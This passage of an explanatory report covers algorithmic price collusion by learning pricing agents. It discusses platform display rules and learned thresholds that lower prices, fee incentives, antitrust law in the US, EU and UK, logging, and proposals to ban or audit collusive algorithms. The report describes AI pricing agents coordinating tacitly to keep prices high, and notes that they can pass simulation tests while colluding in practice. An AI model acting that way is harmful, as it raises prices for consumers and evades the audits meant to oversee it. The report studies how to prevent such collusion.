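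Johnson and his co-authors then tested both rules on Q-learners, with 1,000 runs per setting. Without either rule, prices in the standard market averaged 1.682. The researchers varied the share of customers who saw only the favoured seller, and the table shows the dynamic rule's results at the share where it worked best. In the second market, customers switch far more readily between products.

| Market and rule | Customers covered | Change in price | Change in consumer surplus |
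|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, current prices only | 100% | −7% | −7% |
| Standard, dynamic | 96% | −18% | +25% |
| Close substitutes, current prices only | 100% | −8% | +35% |
| Close substitutes, dynamic | 99% | −15% | +75% |

The dynamic rule worked less well when it covered every customer. Prices jumped back up, probably because a seller without the slot then sold nothing at a wide range of prices and couldn't learn which of those prices were better. Letting the agents see who held the slot raised the best gain in the standard market from 25% to 50%. This suggests that a platform should tell sellers exactly how its rule works.

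The results also depend on how the agents learn. Johnson and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration in the standard market, with 70% of customers covered. The simple rule helped customers in 13% of these combinations and the dynamic rule in 68%. With three sellers, the figures were 0% and 98%.

### Letting the platform learn its own rule

Both of these rules hide products from customers. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) instead trained a platform to choose a price threshold and show every seller at or below it. In each training episode, two Q-learning sellers adapted to the platform's current rule for 50,000 rounds. The platform's reward was the consumer surplus from the next 30 rounds. Because the reward came only after the sellers had adapted, the platform learned a rule's eventual effects rather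 than just its immediate effect on prices.

Consumer surplus came close to its maximum in all ten runs. Both sellers were displayed and charged the lowest price that covered their costs, about 1.24 on the coarse grid of five prices. The platform learned this without seeing inside the sellers' software.

However, a price of 1.24 is well below the competitive price of 1.473 and leaves each seller with roughly half its competitive profit (calculated from the demand formula). The platform's reward counted only what customers gained. A seller with rent and wages to pay might leave the platform, but the experiment doesn't allow sellers to leave.

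Costs are the other difficulty. When the researchers raised the unit cost from 1 to 1.38, a fixed threshold produced no consumer surplus, because no seller could meet it without losing money. A threshold that varied with the sellers' prices did much better, once the platform had trained on some random prices. But Brero and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier workshop version of the paper that this rule did worse than the dynamic display rule when costs differed from those in training. Like an outcome penalty, the learned threshold has to be kept in line with costs, whereas the dynamic rule needs only a margin.

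A platform's choice also depends on its fees. A marketplace that takes a percentage of sales earns more when its sellers collude moderately. In the standard market, two sellers charging 1.70 bring in about 6% more revenue than two charging the competitive price. Lower prices may attract more shoppers, but perhaps not enough to make up for the lost revenue. Johnson and colleagues calculated that, with the dynamic rule covering 70% of customers, the number of shoppers would have to grow by 2% for every 1% gain in consumer surplus for the platform to break even on revenue. Growth of 0.3% was enough where products were close substitutes. A platform that charges a fixed fee per item has a better reason to adopt such a rule, because lower prices can increase the number of items sold.

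Unlike a reward penalty, display rules work even on sellers who would never agree to constrain their own agents. But they affect only sales made through the platform. Petrol stations and retailers with their own websites do not sell through a shared platform, so collusion among them has to be prevented by the design of the agents or by law.

### What the law asks for

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, applies to agreements. Competitors who agree on prices commit a crime, but a firm that keeps its price high only because it expects its rivals to do the same is generally acting within the law. In *Clamp-All v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988), a federal appeals court explained that such pricing is lawful because courts could hardly devise a remedy for it, not because it is desirable. The court asked how anyone could order a firm to set prices without regard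 to its competitors' likely reactions. CURB's penalty is quite close to such an order for pricing software.

State laws have gone further, mainly by restricting pricing tools that firms share. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It bans using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. It also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get past the first stage of a case. New York prohibits residential landlords from using software that coordinates their rents. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Marty and Warin, 2025) describes a separate New York law that requires online sellers to disclose personalised prices. That law addresses a different problem, because an agent can collude while charging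 every customer the same price.

European Union law prohibits agreements between competitors and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) examines the gap this leaves when self-learning algorithms coordinate without an agreement or a concerted practice. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors address algorithmic pricing, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, but guidelines can only interpret the prohibition and can't extend it.

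The European Court of Justice's 2016 *Eturas* ruling matters more for the design of message channels. The operator of a Lithuanian booking system capped travel agencies' discounts at 3% and notified them through the system. The court held that agencies that knew about the cap and didn't object could be liable. By analogy, a pricing agent that receives a rival's proposal and ignores it may leave its owner exposed, particularly if the message's arrival can be proved from a log. The agent should refuse the proposal automatically, record the refusal and alert a person.

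In the UK, the prohibition also requires an agreement or concerted practice, but the CMA can separately investigate a whole market and impose remedies without establishing that firms reached any understanding. This makes the UK better equipped, at least in principle, to deal with agents like Calvano's. The investigation into hotel chains that the CMA opened in February 2026 concerns the more familiar suspicion that the chains shared sensitive information through a data provider.

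The CMA's advice to businesses in March 2026 came close to recommending the designs in the earlier sections. It suggested auditing data and algorithms, stress-testing the wording of prompts, and including "explicit anti-collusion constraints" when a language model helps set prices. None of these steps is a legal duty. The CMA also cited the fragility study as showing that having more agents, and more varied ones, reduces the risk. That is a little too reassuring, because three patient agents in that study charged higher prices than two did. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the CMA added that businesses remain responsible for prices their AI systems shape and must test and govern those systems.

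UK regulators then turned to agents that shop for consumers. In October, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by the CMA and three other regulators, set out how existing law applies to personal agents. The CMA's November statement (2026) on the launch of Meta's agent, Muse, was expressly about consumer protection. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), a law firm summary, reports that some respondents to a related study wanted traceable logs of what agents do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets*, a briefing from another firm, says UK agencies are considering whether their powers to set conduct requirements for the most powerful digital firms could apply to systems of agents. Such powers might one day support a display rule, though that is speculation.

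None of these competition laws or guidance documents requires an ordinary seller to constrain its agent's objective or log the agent's communications. The RealPage settlement binds one vendor, and the record-keeping rules for algorithmic traders are part of financial regulation. For other sellers, constraining the agent and keeping a log is evidence that they took care to avoid collusion.

A complete log can show that two agents never exchanged a proposal, but it can also prove that they did, so a firm worried about incriminating itself may prefer not to keep one. The CMA's leniency policy gives the firm some reason to keep a log, because the policy now covers firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and a firm that wants to confess needs evidence to give the authority. The CMA also offers informants up to £250,000, so a firm can't count on its staff to stay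 silent.

### Whether to make a constraint compulsory

Joseph Harrington, whose cartel model inspired Garra's penalty, has proposed closing the gap by prohibiting certain pricing algorithms themselves. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argues that collusion by programs that choose their own pricing rules doesn't violate Section 1, because nobody has agreed to anything. Under his proposal, a court would examine the properties of a firm's algorithm and wouldn't need to find an agreement.

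Harrington proposes a research programme to decide which properties to ban. Researchers would first simulate markets in which learning agents sometimes collude and sometimes compete. They would then look for properties of the pricing rules that are present when prices are high and absent when prices are competitive. Finally, they would stop the agents from learning rules with those properties and check whether prices fell.

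The CURB experiments come close to carrying out the final step for retaliation. Penalising retaliation alone didn't restore competitive prices, but CURB's full method did, so a workable ban might have to cover how agents explore as well as how they react.

The best argument for a mandate is that it binds every firm, so none of them has to worry about being first.

Marty and Warin, in a paper for a Canadian government consultation, warn that strict rules could discourage pricing software that lowers costs or benefits customers. How much this matters depends on how often the software colludes. If it saved each firm in the standard market 0.05 per unit, banning it would raise the competitive price by about 0.04, whereas collusion at 1.70 raises the price by about 0.23. On price alone, a ban would be worthwhile only if the software led to collusion at that price in more than about one market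 in five. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that proportion for real markets. A rule that constrained the software without banning it would be justified at a lower rate of collusion.

Verification is a harder problem. Marty and Warin point out that reading a program's code may reveal nothing if the program learned to collude after it was written. They suggest that regulators test algorithms in simulations. But an agent's behaviour changes with its partner, prompt and market, so a firm could pass the test and still charge high prices in practice. Regret audits don't require choosing a simulated opponent, but they need a very large number of sales.

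Firms also have a fair claim to secrecy. A firm has to protect its pricing rule as well as the cost data and discounts in its log, because a rival that knew the rule could exploit it. The second row of the adoption table covers the case where a rival has that knowledge. Confidential testing by an authority would address most of this concern, though it wouldn't help a firm whose vendor also serves its rivals.

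Marty and Warin list several other proposals, including a presumption of coordination when a concentrated industry that relies heavily on algorithms has sustained high prices that costs don't explain. Firms would then have to show that their algorithms worked independently. This would give them a reason to keep logs and test results without requiring it, but an honest firm whose prices had risen with demand would also have to prove its innocence. Another proposal is to require some randomness in prices so that firms can't move in perfect step. That would be a poor general rule, since the seller in Arunachaleswaran's example kept prices high by choosing them at random.

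Compulsory logging is easier to defend than a compulsory objective. It doesn't require anyone to know the competitive price, it barely changes the profit of a firm that competes rather than colludes, and it stops firms from gaining an advantage by keeping no records. Marty and Warin favour closer monitoring of concentrated markets with transparent prices, and those markets would be a sensible place to start requiring logs.
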